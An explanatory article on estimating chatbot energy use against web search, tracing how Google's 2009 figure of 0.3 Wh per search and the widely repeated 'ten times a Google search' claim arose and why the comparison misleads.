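# Comparing AI chatbots with web search to estimate energy and computing demand

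## What is compared, and why web search is the yardstick

According to a widely repeated claim, one answer from an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours of energy, ten times as much as a Google search, which uses about 0.3. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) checked 100 articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and found that 53 gave either the ratio or the 3 watt-hour figure.

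For ordinary text prompts, current estimates no longer support the claim. The research group Epoch AI recalculated the figure in February 2025 and got roughly 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT answer. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates and gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. The usual figure for a search is still the 0.3 watt-hours that Google published in 2009. By these figures, a chat answer and a search use about the same amount of energy. Heavier work uses far more, with *TokWatt* estimating 150 watt-hours for a task given to a coding agent (a system that works through many steps after a single request).

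The estimated ratio of a chatbot query's energy use to a web search's fell from about ten to about one in under two years, although nobody published a new measurement of a search's energy use in that time. This is a good reason to examine how the comparison works before trusting any version of it.

### The calculation

Every estimate of this kind rests on one identity:

total energy = number of queries × average energy per query

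A "query" here is either a search, meaning one request to a web search engine that returns a results page, or a prompt, meaning one message a person sends to a chatbot or agent. Energy per query is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Totals for countries or industries are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the energy use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, about what Germany generates in a year.

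Take some invented numbers. People send a chatbot one billion prompts a day, and the average answer uses 1 Wh.

- Per day: 1 billion × 1 Wh = 1 billion Wh, which is 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh).
- Per year: 1 GWh × 365 = 365 GWh, or 0.365 TWh.
- Average power: 1 GWh ÷ 24 hours = about 0.042 gigawatts, or 42 megawatts.

The terawatt-hours measure energy, and the megawatts are the average rate at which the data centres draw it over day and night. The peak will be higher. Both figures scale in proportion to the number of prompts and the energy per prompt. At 0.3 Wh instead of 1 Wh, a billion prompts a day come to 12.5 megawatts, which is Epoch AI's figure for ChatGPT at late-2024 traffic. Bahi states the same rule per person. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, they draw one gigawatt on average, about the output of a large power reactor.

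People make mistakes even in simple unit conversions. Google put the energy used by a search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, which is 0.3 Wh, but ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* converted it to 0.03 Wh. If a chatbot answer uses 0.3 Wh, that error alone would bring back the tenfold ratio between it and a search.

A subtler mistake is to use a median as the average. The identity holds only for the mean, but several of the best-known chatbot figures are medians, and a minority of very long answers pulls the mean well above the median. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models. At that figure, a billion queries a day would use 0.31 GWh, but the paper's own total is 0.7 GWh. Part of the gap is a factor of 1.31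 added for uneven demand through the day, spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from the long answers. If one query in ten produces the much longer output typical of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the total rises to 1.7 GWh. Multiplying a median by a traffic count therefore gives a total that is too low, possibly by a factor of several.

### Three comparisons that get mixed up

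Most arguments about chatbots and search involve one of three comparisons, and it is common to start with one and finish with another.

Comparing the watt-hours used by a chatbot prompt and a web search gives an estimate of how much more electricity data centres use when someone asks a chatbot instead of a search engine. It assumes that one prompt replaces one search, but a person may need four searches to settle what one prompt would, or the reverse. The comparison also doesn't give total electricity use, and even a large ratio can be of no practical interest to the person choosing if both quantities are tiny. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculated that an average American household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

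One way to compare chatbots with web search is to count the queries each receives. ChatGPT alone handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog, here's what you can do* (2026). Such counts can show how widely people have adopted chatbots and, over time, may help to show whether they are leaving search engines. But two services with equal traffic can differ a hundredfold in electricity use, so estimating energy also requires multiplying the count by the average energy per query. For chatbots, that average depends heavily on what people ask for.

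The replacement scenario is a hypothetical that multiplies the number of searches by the energy of a chatbot answer. *Misinformation by Omission* dealt with the ratio, while *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) examined how energy use and emissions would change if AI-augmented queries replaced all searches. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a recent report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, estimates that doing all conventional searches as simple AI text queries would use under 4 TWh of electricity a year. That is less than 1% of what data centres use now.

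That result shows only that plain text answers, at the scale of search, would not strain the electricity supply. It is not a forecast of AI's demand, because it leaves out everything people do with AI that they never did with a search engine. According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

People often mistake the ratio of energy per prompt to energy per search for a measure of chatbots' demand on the power grid. Even if a prompt did use ten times the energy of a search, chatbots would use ten times as much energy as search engines only if they handled as many queries. Converting that ratio into an amount of electricity would also require knowing how much search engines used.

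### Why search

The identity doesn't require a comparison with a search engine. Google's researchers have compared a chatbot prompt with nine seconds of television, and microwaves and light bulbs are also common comparisons. Web search remains the usual yardstick more for historical reasons than engineering ones.

Web search is a familiar yardstick. Nearly everyone online has typed a few words into a search box and received an answer, and a chatbot looks much the same to the user. People also have at least a rough idea of the enormous scale of search. Oviedo and colleagues use a figure of about 10 billion searches a day worldwide. Google handles most of them, so its figure could represent web search as a whole.

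Google had also published such a figure in January 2009, in response to claims that a typical search used half the energy of boiling a kettle. Google (2009) put the figure at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours per search. It also used the search as a unit of comparison, writing that driving an average car for one kilometre produces as much greenhouse gas as a thousand searches. A few months later Hölzle (2009), then Google's senior vice president for operations, defended the energy use of online services by comparing them with what they replaced, such as post, business travel and driving. So the habit of judging a digital service against the older thing it displaces already existed, but search was then the new service being judged.

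Google's figure for the energy used by a search was in public use long before chatbots. In 2019, a British newspaper columnist wrote that a Google search used enough energy to power a low-energy bulb for an hour. Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* checked the claim against Google's figure and got 108 seconds for a 10-watt bulb. The company disclosures in Bahi's database, from Google, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral, all date from 2025. So for more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, there was no official figure for a chatbot answer, and a ratio to the official search figure was an easy way to fill the gap.

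Finally, many people first saw chatbots as a rival to search, and that idea persists. In the ABC News article, Sasha Luccioni, who also led the study of the 100 news articles, advises against using AI for directions, store hours or recipes, which people used to look up without it. Search is a fair comparison for these tasks because the same person would have typed nearly the same words into Google a few years ago. It is much less clear what to compare with writing a computer program, since search never did that job.

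### What a per-query figure counts

Two figures for "one query" may cover quite different things, and a handful of terms is enough to see how.

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text. During training, computers work through the text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 with 26 zeros) and a chatbot response takes about 100 trillion, so one training run requires about as many calculations as a trillion responses. Most per-query figures leave out training, which is reasonable for estimating how much energy one more prompt uses, but estimates for the whole industry have to include it. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes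 a share of the energy for developing the model, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model call is one run of a model on one input, producing one output. A prompt in simple chat may cause a single call, but an agent can make a great many calls after one prompt, rereading its growing notes each time. Oviedo and colleagues define a query as one input and the output the model produces for it, and they treat an agent's job as several queries. Multiplying their energy per query by the number of messages people send to ChatGPT therefore works only if each message causes one call.

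Energy figures also depend on the system boundary, the list of what they include. Google's study of its Gemini chatbot, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), counts four parts: the specialised AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers, machines that sit idle in case of a surge or a failure, and building overheads such as cooling. It leaves out training, networks outside the data centre, and the user's phone or laptop. With all four parts included, the median text prompt uses 0.24 Wh. A narrower method that counts only active chips gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt.

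The measurement boundary explains only part of that difference. The chips account for 58% of the fuller figure, or 0.14 Wh, and the narrower method gives a lower figure still because, as Bahi points out, it also samples busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres. Since the two methods differ by a factor of 2.4 for the same prompts at the same company, readers should be cautious about ratios between figures from different sources. Among the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 count the AI chips and only one fully counts idle machines.

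Analysts usually add the building's overheads using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, every watt-hour used by the servers requires another 0.1 watt-hour for cooling, power conversion and other overheads. PUE is one of the smaller sources of error. The values Bahi collected range from 1.09 to 1.27, and going from the lowest to the highest changes an estimate by about 17%.

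### Looking up pages and writing text

Even with matching boundaries, a chatbot and a search engine do different work. A search engine does much of its work in advance. It collects web pages and builds an index that lists which pages contain which words, like the index at the back of a book. When a search arrives, servers look up the words, rank the matching pages and send back a list. According to Google's 2009 account, each server involved works on an average search for a few thousandths of a second, and the work of building the index is spread across all searches.

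To compose an answer, a chatbot's model first processes the whole prompt in one pass. It then generates a token, adds it to the text, and runs again to generate the next, until the answer is complete. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion such parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, about 400 words, which gives the 100 trillion operations mentioned above. Energy use therefore grows with the length of the answer. When Oviedo and colleagues modelled outputs about 15 times longer than usual, the median energy rose 13-fold.

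Energy use varies less between searches than between prompts, so a single average describes searches better. Oviedo and colleagues call the two "fundamentally different workloads" and use the search figure only as a rough historical reference point. The two have also become harder to separate since 2009, because Google now places AI-generated overviews in its search results. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) noted that these overviews may have raised the energy of a search above the 2009 figure, while better chips and data centres may have lowered it below that figure.

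## What the figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search measures

Google published the figure of 0.3 watt-hours on 11 January 2009, in a blog post answering a story in that day's Sunday Times of London. The newspaper had reported that a typical Google search produces about 7 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) and that boiling a kettle produces about 15. The story's subheading, quoted in Xconomy's *Tempest in a Tea Kettle* (2009), credited the comparison to Harvard physicist Alex Wissner-Gross.

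Wissner-Gross soon disowned it. In TechNewsWorld's *Harvard Physicist Sets Record Straight on Internet Carbon Study*, he said that his study never mentioned Google and that he had no idea where the kettle numbers came from. He estimated that browsing a website produces about 20 milligrams of CO2 per second, so reaching 7 grams would take almost six minutes. According to CIO's *Harvard academic refutes Google carbon footprint story*, the newspaper had never seen his paper. The websites he studied typically ran on a few servers, and visitors' own computers used most of the energy, so an average for such sites is a poor guide to Google's data centres.

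Other outsiders had guessed at similar numbers. *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* (Boulton, 2009) reported one estimate of 1 to 10 grams per search and another of 7 to 10. Google treated its electricity use as a trade secret at the time, so nobody outside the company could check these estimates.

In Google's reply, Urs Hölzle gave figures of 0.3 Wh (about 1 kilojoule) and 0.2 grams of CO2 per search. The newspaper's figure was 7 grams, 35 times as much. Google's two figures imply about 670 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate 7 grams corresponds to 10.5 Wh. This may explain the 2019 claim by a Sunday Times columnist that the energy used by one search could power a low-energy bulb for an hour, which would take about 10 Wh. Full Fact noticed that the claim resembled the paper's old story but could not trace its source.

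Google's later disclosures are strong evidence against the higher figure of 10.5 Wh per search. In September 2011 the company revealed that it drew 260 million watts continuously (MIT Technology Review, *What It Takes to Power Google*, 2011). It was then handling at least a billion searches a day. At 10.5 Wh each, those searches would have needed about 440 million watts, far more than the whole company used.

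### What Google counted and what it left unsaid

Google counted the energy each server uses in the few thousandths of a second it works on a search, and the energy used to build the index, but did not explain its method. It did not say how many servers an average search involves, how much power they draw or how it divided the energy for the index among searches. Nor did it mention cooling, or the networks that carry the search and the results. The figure clearly excludes the user's device, because Google remarked that a personal computer would use more energy during a search than Google's servers would. The remark is believable, since a computer drawing 100 watts uses about 0.3 watt-hours in ten seconds. It also means that counting the device would have more than doubled the total.

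Four months later, in Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009), Hölzle wrote that the company's engineers had "crunched the numbers". He equated 15,000 searches with a cheeseburger and 3.1 million with an average American household's monthly electricity use, among other everyday equivalents. These only restate the original estimate in other units. He also wrote that Google had cut energy use in its data centres by over 50 percent. The Register complained in *Google blames cheeseburgers for destroying the planet* that he had not said what the cut was relative to.

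It also isn't clear whether Google counted idle machines. A search engine needs enough machines for the busiest minute of the day, and they draw power in the quiet hours too. Google's description of servers working for thousandths of a second would fit a count of busy time alone. For Gemini prompts, a narrow count and a full one differ by a factor of 2.4, and a similar gap is possible for search. Willison (2009), a programmer, suggested on his blog that the 7 grams spread all of Google's spare capacity over its searches, while the 0.2 grams covered only the servers processing a query. That can't be quite right, since Wissner-Gross never made a calculation for Google, and Google did include the index.

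The 2011 disclosure implies the same figure as the 2009 one. According to Popular Science's *Google Releases its Energy Consumption Numbers* (2011), searches accounted for 12.5 million of the 260 million watts, and Google handled a billion searches a day. Over 24 hours, 12.5 million watts comes to 300 million watt-hours, or exactly 0.3 Wh per search. The match is so exact that someone at Google may simply have multiplied the 2009 figure by a round billion, in which case the second disclosure adds no evidence.

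Even if Google did measure the 12.5 million watts, the search count used with it may have been too low. Only a year later, Google (2012) reported 100 billion searches a month, or about 3.3 billion a day. Traffic is unlikely to have tripled in that year, so "a billion" was probably a loose lower bound. Dividing the same power by 3 billion searches a day gives 0.1 Wh each, so the 0.3 Wh figure could have been three times too high even when it was fairly new.

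### How a search engine answers a search

The steps of a search show where the energy goes, and why an average per search is partly a matter of bookkeeping.

1. **Crawling.** Programs fetch web pages and return to them to look for changes. In 2012 Google's servers indexed 20 billion pages a day, about six for every search it received.
2. **Indexing.** Other programs build the index, cut it into pieces and store copies of each piece on many machines. Between 1999 and 2009 the delay before a changed page showed up in results fell from months to minutes, according to Google's *WSDM09 keynote* (2009), so this work now runs continuously.
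3. **Caching.** The search engine keeps ready-made results for popular searches. An industry analyst told TechNewsWorld that a search for news of a film star would be easy for this reason, while a search for Cicero's works might have to go deep into the network.
4. **Lookup and ranking.** If no stored result will do, the machines holding the pieces of the index look for matching pages at the same time, and the system ranks what they find.

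The energy for crawling and indexing depends on the size of the web and how often it changes. If people searched half as much, this energy would hardly fall, so the amount per search would nearly double. Lookup and ranking energy grows with the number of searches, and a good cache reduces it. Standby power is harder to assign to individual searches. By 2009, Google held its whole index in memory, which draws electricity whether or not anyone is searching.

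Splitting up the index makes search fast. *Web Search for a Planet*, by Barroso, Dean and Hoelzle, explains that this division lets a single search use many processors at once, in clusters of more than 15,000 ordinary PCs. Moving the index into memory spread each search across even more machines. Labnol's *Single Google Query uses 1000 Machines in 0.2 seconds* reports, from a talk by the Google engineer Jeff Dean, that one search involved about 1,000 machines, up from 12 before the change.

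That number allows a rough check on the 2009 figure. If 1,000 machines each work for three thousandths of a second, the total is three machine-seconds. At an assumed 300 watts per machine, including its share of cooling, the search would use 900 joules, close to Google's kilojoule. "A few thousandths" could also mean two or five, which would give 600 or 1,500 joules. Still, these estimates are all within a factor of two of Google's figure, and they were calculated without it. They also suggest that the lookup made up a large part of the total.

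A person who asks a chatbot instead of searching saves only the energy used for lookup and ranking, because the crawling continues regardless. That saving is smaller than the average energy per search, which includes a share of the crawling. The average is the right quantity for estimating how much energy all searches use in a year.

### Whether the figure still holds

No newer figure for a search appears to exist. Oviedo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of none and that 0.3 Wh was probably too high for a search today. When Full Fact asked Google in 2019, it said only that its data centres had become more efficient. Google has since measured its Gemini chatbot in detail, which makes the lack of a newer search figure more noticeable.

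Better hardware is the main reason to expect a figure below 0.3 Wh. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's data centres delivered over six times more computing per unit of electricity in 2024 than five years earlier. If a search still took 0.3 Wh in 2019 and needed the same amount of computing in 2024, its energy use would have fallen to about 0.05 Wh.

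The sixfold gain can't simply be applied to search, for two reasons. It is an average over all of Google's machines, including specialised AI chips, and the ordinary servers that do most of the work of a conventional search may have improved less. Engineers can also use efficiency gains to do more computing for each search. Dean said in his 2009 talk that Google's searches and its total processing power had both grown about a thousandfold over the previous ten years, which implies that computing per search had stayed roughly level while the machines improved. It is unknown whether that continued. Since 2019 Google has used language models, starting with BERT, to help interpret searches and rank pages, and these take more computing than matching words.

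A conventional search that returns only links probably uses less than 0.3 Wh, which would weaken the finding that a chatbot answer and a search now use about the same energy. If a search uses 0.05 Wh, a chatbot answer at 0.3 Wh uses six times as much. The finding compares a recent estimate for chatbots with a 2009 estimate for search, so only the chatbot figure reflects the years of hardware improvements since then.

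### AI answers inside Google Search

However, most people no longer get a plain search from Google. AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini models generate and that appear above the links. AI Mode is a version of search that works like a chatbot, giving a written answer and allowing follow-up questions.

AI Overviews and AI Mode have spread quickly. In May 2026, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). Google Search had over 3 billion users, so most Search users probably see a machine-written answer at least once a month. In July, Google's chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that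 by October Google was also merging them with traditional search. Searches in AI Mode were about three times longer than traditional ones, and one in five involved voice, images or documents.

These numbers are counts of people, so someone who sees one AI Overview a month counts the same as someone who sees fifty a day. Estimating energy use requires the share of searches that produce an AI answer.

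Google has not said how much energy an AI Overview takes. In Scientific American's *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* (2024), Sasha Luccioni said her team had estimated, without measuring Google's system, that generating text takes about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. Google has instead reported changes in cost. A spokesperson told the magazine that the machine costs of AI responses had fallen 80 percent since the feature's first trials. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported a further cut of more than 30 percent after a move to newer models, and in July he said the cost of AI Mode responses was at its lowest since launch. Energy per answer has probably fallen too, but costs also include the price of chips, so the percentages can't be converted into watt-hours.

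The effect on the comparison is easier to see with a formula:

average energy per search = energy of the lookup + (share of searches with an AI answer × energy of an AI answer)

In an invented example, a lookup uses 0.1 Wh, an AI answer within search adds 0.3 Wh, and a chatbot answer uses 0.3 Wh. If no searches include AI answers, the chatbot uses three times as much energy as a search. If half of them do, the average search uses 0.25 Wh and the ratio drops to 1.2. If all of them do, a search uses 0.4 Wh, which is more than the chatbot. The ratio falls without any gain in efficiency, because the searches used as a baseline for AI's energy use now include AI answers themselves.

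Anyone using the comparison therefore has to specify which kind of search they mean. Someone deciding between ChatGPT and Google in 2026 needs the average energy use of a Google search, including AI answers. Answering the older question of how much more energy it takes to write an answer than to list links requires a figure for searches without AI answers. Such searches have become hard to isolate, and in 2024 users had no simple way to turn off AI Overviews.

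What counts as one search is also becoming less clear. In May 2026, Google announced search agents that keep running in the background without the user submitting a new query (PPC Land, *Google I/O 2026 the search changes SEOs did not expect*, 2026). These agents use energy, but there may be no new search to divide it by.

### A check against Google's electricity use

Google's total electricity use provides one outside check on the 0.3 Wh figure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, including 42.4 TWh in data centres, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which at 0.3 Wh each would use 1.5 TWh, about 3.5% of the data-centre total. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

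| Assumed energy per search | Energy for 5 trillion searches | Share of Alphabet's data-centre electricity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Wh | 0.15 TWh | 0.4% |
| 0.3 Wh | 1.5 TWh | 3.5% |
| 3 Wh | 15 TWh | 35% |
| 8.5 Wh | 42.5 TWh | 100% |

The bottom row is an upper limit. An average search cannot use more than about 8.5 Wh, because at that level searches would take all the electricity Google's data centres use. The real limit must be much lower, since the same data centres also run YouTube, Gmail and a large cloud business and train Google's AI models.

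The check is weak because it only rules out figures above the ceiling. The 0.3 Wh figure passes, but so would one ten times smaller, and even 3 Wh is arithmetically possible. Alphabet's accounts divide electricity between data centres and offices but not by product, so they contain no figure for search to compare with the 1.5 TWh. The check also can't show how much of the 1.5 TWh goes into AI answers.

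Google's total electricity use is more informative about growth. It was a little over 2 TWh in 2010, according to eWeek's *Google Reveals Energy Consumption to Tout Green Efforts*, and has grown roughly twentyfold in the 15 years since. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that it rose 37% in 2025 alone, an increase of nearly 12 TWh. That is about eight times what all of Google's searches would use at 0.3 Wh each. Conventional search could not have caused the increase unless the 0.3 Wh figure, which dates from 2009, is far too low, and the evidence on hardware suggests it is too high.

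## How the claim of ten times a Google search arose

The tenfold ratio compares about 3 watt-hours for a chatbot answer with 0.3 watt-hours for a Google search. Google supplied the search figure. The chatbot figure came from two February 2023 publications, a news story about costs and a model of how many servers ChatGPT needed. Neither involved measuring electricity use. In October 2023, Alex de Vries, a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam and founder of the research company Digiconomist, converted both into watt-hours.

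### Hennessy's remark

John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in an interview that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. The Reuters story, which Inquirer Business (2023) also carried, was about how chatbots might affect Google's profits. Hennessy expected the expense to fall quickly and called the cost of inference "a couple year problem at worst".

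Reuters did not report how Hennessy arrived at ten, but he may have compared costs like those given elsewhere in the story. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put ChatGPT's computing cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a Google search cost about a fifth of a cent, which is a tenth of two cents. If Hennessy made this comparison, he was comparing a search with a whole conversation, which may contain several prompts, and the ratio for a single prompt would be lower.

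Another Morgan Stanley estimate in the same story implies a much lower ratio. The analysts projected that Google's expenses could rise by $6 billion a year if ChatGPT-like AI answered half of its queries in 50 words each. Half of Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 is 1.65 trillion, so each answer would add about 0.36 cents. Adding the fifth of a cent for the search itself gives 0.56 cents, a little under three times the cost of an ordinary search.

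Eight months later, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, de Vries (2023) multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh per search by Hennessy's factor of ten and got about 3 Wh per chatbot interaction. This calculation is valid only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a search and of a chatbot answer, which is unlikely.

### The server model behind 2.9 watt-hours

De Vries backed up the 3 Wh with a second estimate, which is where the more exact figure of 2.9 comes from. It started with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, set out to estimate what ChatGPT cost to run. Since they had to guess at several unknowns, they built the estimate from assumptions:

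1. ChatGPT has 13 million users a day, and each gets 15 responses. That makes 195 million responses a day.
2. Each response takes 2,000 tokens, and the model has 175 billion parameters. Serving them all takes 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, or 28,936 chips.
3. A chip costs $1 an hour. The whole fleet then costs about $694,000 a day, which is 0.36 cents per response.

De Vries added the electricity, using a power demand of 6.5 kilowatts (kW) per server:

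3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day

564 MWh ÷ 195 million responses = 2.9 Wh per response

The 2.9 Wh figure is an estimated energy total divided by an estimated number of responses. Patel and Ahmad's model based the number of servers on the number of responses, so if they had assumed twice as many users, the model would have needed twice as many servers and the result would still be 2.9 Wh. The figure therefore depends only on their guesses about how much computing a response takes and how much power a server draws.

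| Assumption | Likely effect on the 2.9 Wh |
|---|---|
| A response takes 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words | Too high for ordinary chat |
| The model has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token | Reasonable for early 2023, too high for many later models |
| The hardware is idle half the time | Could err either way, since a busier fleet would need fewer servers |
| Servers draw their full 6.5 kW day and night | Too high, because an idle server draws less |
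| The software is twice as efficient as a standard Nvidia package and does its arithmetic with compact 8-bit numbers | Too low if OpenAI had not yet managed this, too high once software improved further |
| Cooling and other building overheads use nothing | Too low, by roughly 10 to 25% |

The assumed length of a response affects the estimate most. In a model like this one, computing grows roughly in proportion to both tokens and parameters. Cutting the response to Epoch AI's 500 tokens lowers the estimate from 2.9 Wh to 0.72 Wh, and also cutting the parameters to Epoch AI's 100 billion lowers it to 0.41 Wh, close to Epoch AI's result. So a good part of the apparent improvement between 2023 and 2025 comes from a lower guess about how much a chatbot writes, and ChatGPT's actual answers may not have become four times shorter.

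The treatment of idle time also pushes the figure up. Patel and Ahmad included enough servers for them to be idle half the time, but de Vries counted all of them as running at full power around the clock. If an idle server drew 30% of its full power (an illustrative figure), the average would be about 4.2 kW per server and the result would be 1.9 Wh per request. De Vries evidently saw his figure as a ceiling, because he wrote that ChatGPT used "at most" 2.9 Wh per request.

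He also had one measurement to compare it with. BLOOM, an openly available model of about the same size as GPT-3, had used 914 kilowatt-hours to handle 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. This is the best evidence that a few watt-hours per answer was a sensible guess at the time. But ChatGPT would have handled that many requests in under two minutes, going by SemiAnalysis's numbers. With so little traffic, BLOOM's chips were probably idle much of the time, which raises the energy per request.

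The agreement between 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh made each estimate look more reliable than it was. One came from a ratio of costs and a search figure from 2009, and the other from assumptions about servers. The two estimates would have disagreed if the first had used other published cost figures.

### Why a cost ratio is not an energy ratio

Patel and Ahmad put the cost of a Google search at 1.06 cents and that of a ChatGPT response at 0.36 cents. Taken at face value, these figures mean a search cost about three times as much as a chatbot answer, the reverse of what Hennessy said.

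The 0.36 cents covers only computing hardware, whereas Patel and Ahmad got 1.06 cents by spreading Google's operating costs, including staff, advertising and web crawling, over its searches. Those costs included the roughly $20 billion that Google paid to be the default search engine on Apple's products. Neither figure is a good guide to how much electricity a search uses.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of a fifth of a cent is much lower, presumably because the bank left most of these costs out. The two estimates also use different search counts. Patel and Ahmad used 320,000 a second, or about 27.6 billion a day, while Morgan Stanley used 3.3 trillion a year, or about 9 billion a day. With the bank's count, the SemiAnalysis method would give 3.2 cents per search, sixteen times the bank's estimate.

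De Vries's first method can be repeated with these costs, multiplying 0.3 Wh by the cost ratio each time:

- Hennessy's ratio of 10 gives 3 Wh.
- SemiAnalysis's cost for a ChatGPT response and Morgan Stanley's for a search give a ratio of 1.8, and so 0.54 Wh.
- SemiAnalysis's costs for both give a ratio of 0.34, and so 0.1 Wh.

The answer varies thirtyfold depending on whose accounts one uses, so the method is close to useless for estimating energy.

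More accurate cost figures still wouldn't show how much energy each service uses, because electricity is a small part of the cost of both a chatbot response and a search. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a response that uses 2.9 Wh needs 0.029 cents of electricity, about 8% of SemiAnalysis's estimated cost of 0.36 cents. A search that uses 0.3 Wh needs 0.003 cents of electricity, or 1.5% of Morgan Stanley's estimated 0.2 cents. With these numbers, the chatbot response uses almost ten times as much energy as the search but costs less than twice as much. Most of the chatbot's cost is the price of chips, so a cheaper chip of the same design would lower the cost ratio without saving any electricity.

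Richard Socher, who ran the search engine You.com, told Reuters that adding AI chat and other generative features had raised the company's expenses by 30 to 50 percent. That is far less than a tenfold increase, but it refers to the company's total expenses, not the cost per query.

Current prices give another comparison. Developers can buy searches and chatbot answers through an API, a connection that lets their software use another company's service for a fee. Brave, a smaller search company, charges $5 for a thousand searches on its price page, *Getting started*. OpenAI charges $10 in *Flagship models*, plus a fee for the text that the model reads, and Google charges $14. Willison (2026) lists prices for several cheap language models, including Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google chose for the AI features in its search engine. The table compares the price of one search with that of one 500-token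 answer. It leaves out the cost of reading the question, which is very small for a short question.

| Purchase, late 2026 | Listed price | Price of one search or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search from Brave | $5 per 1,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Search from OpenAI | $10 per 1,000 | 1 cent |
| Search from Google | $14 per 1,000 | 1.4 cents |
| Answer from GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 per million output tokens | 0.025 cents |
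| Answer from Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $7.50 per million output tokens | 0.38 cents |
| Answer from GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 per million output tokens | 2 cents |

An answer from the cheapest models costs a twentieth as much as the cheapest search, while one from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, costs four times as much as that search. Answers were already cheap in May 2025, when Google charged $35 per thousand searches, or 3.5 cents each, and a 500-token answer from its Gemini 2.5 Flash model cost about 0.03 cents. Converting today's prices into energy the way de Vries converted Hennessy's remark could produce an estimate for a chatbot answer anywhere from a fiftieth of a search's energy to four times as much, depending on the model and search chosen.

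Prices are a poor guide to energy use because companies set them for commercial reasons. According to Willison, Google scheduled the price of another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to double on 1 December 2026, but the electricity used per token surely did not double that day. OpenAI charges three times its standard rate for its fastest service and will charge six times that rate from March 2027. A search price may include a large profit or the cost of maintaining an index of the web, and most people never pay it, because advertisers fund their searches.

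The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of an answer. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never asked for, and customers pay for those too. Willison considers price per token a misleading comparison because models now use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. A single request to Gemini can also set off several Google searches, and Google bills the developer for each one.

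### How an upper limit became a fact

The 2.9 Wh figure reached a much larger audience in January 2024, when the IEA published *Electricity 2024*. The passage, reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), compares the "average electricity demand" of a Google search, 0.3 Wh, with 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, then estimates the effect on all searches. It omits de Vries's "at most", so his upper limit looks like a typical value.

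The IEA almost certainly took the number from de Vries. In the next paragraph of its report, the IEA estimated that 100,000 Nvidia servers use an average of 7.3 TWh a year, which is the midpoint of the 5.7 to 8.9 TWh range de Vries had given for the same servers. His range was for servers running at full capacity, so here too the IEA treated an upper limit as an average. S&P Global (2024) repeated the comparison between ChatGPT and Google for its business readers on 24 January.

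In May 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit, included the comparison in the key messages of its report *Powering Intelligence*. The report also repeated de Vries's other figures, including 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a Google search with AI built in. The 8.9 Wh figure is a mistake, because de Vries divided the electricity for SemiAnalysis's hypothetical Google servers by 9 billion searches a day, when SemiAnalysis had sized them for 27.6 billion. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh again.

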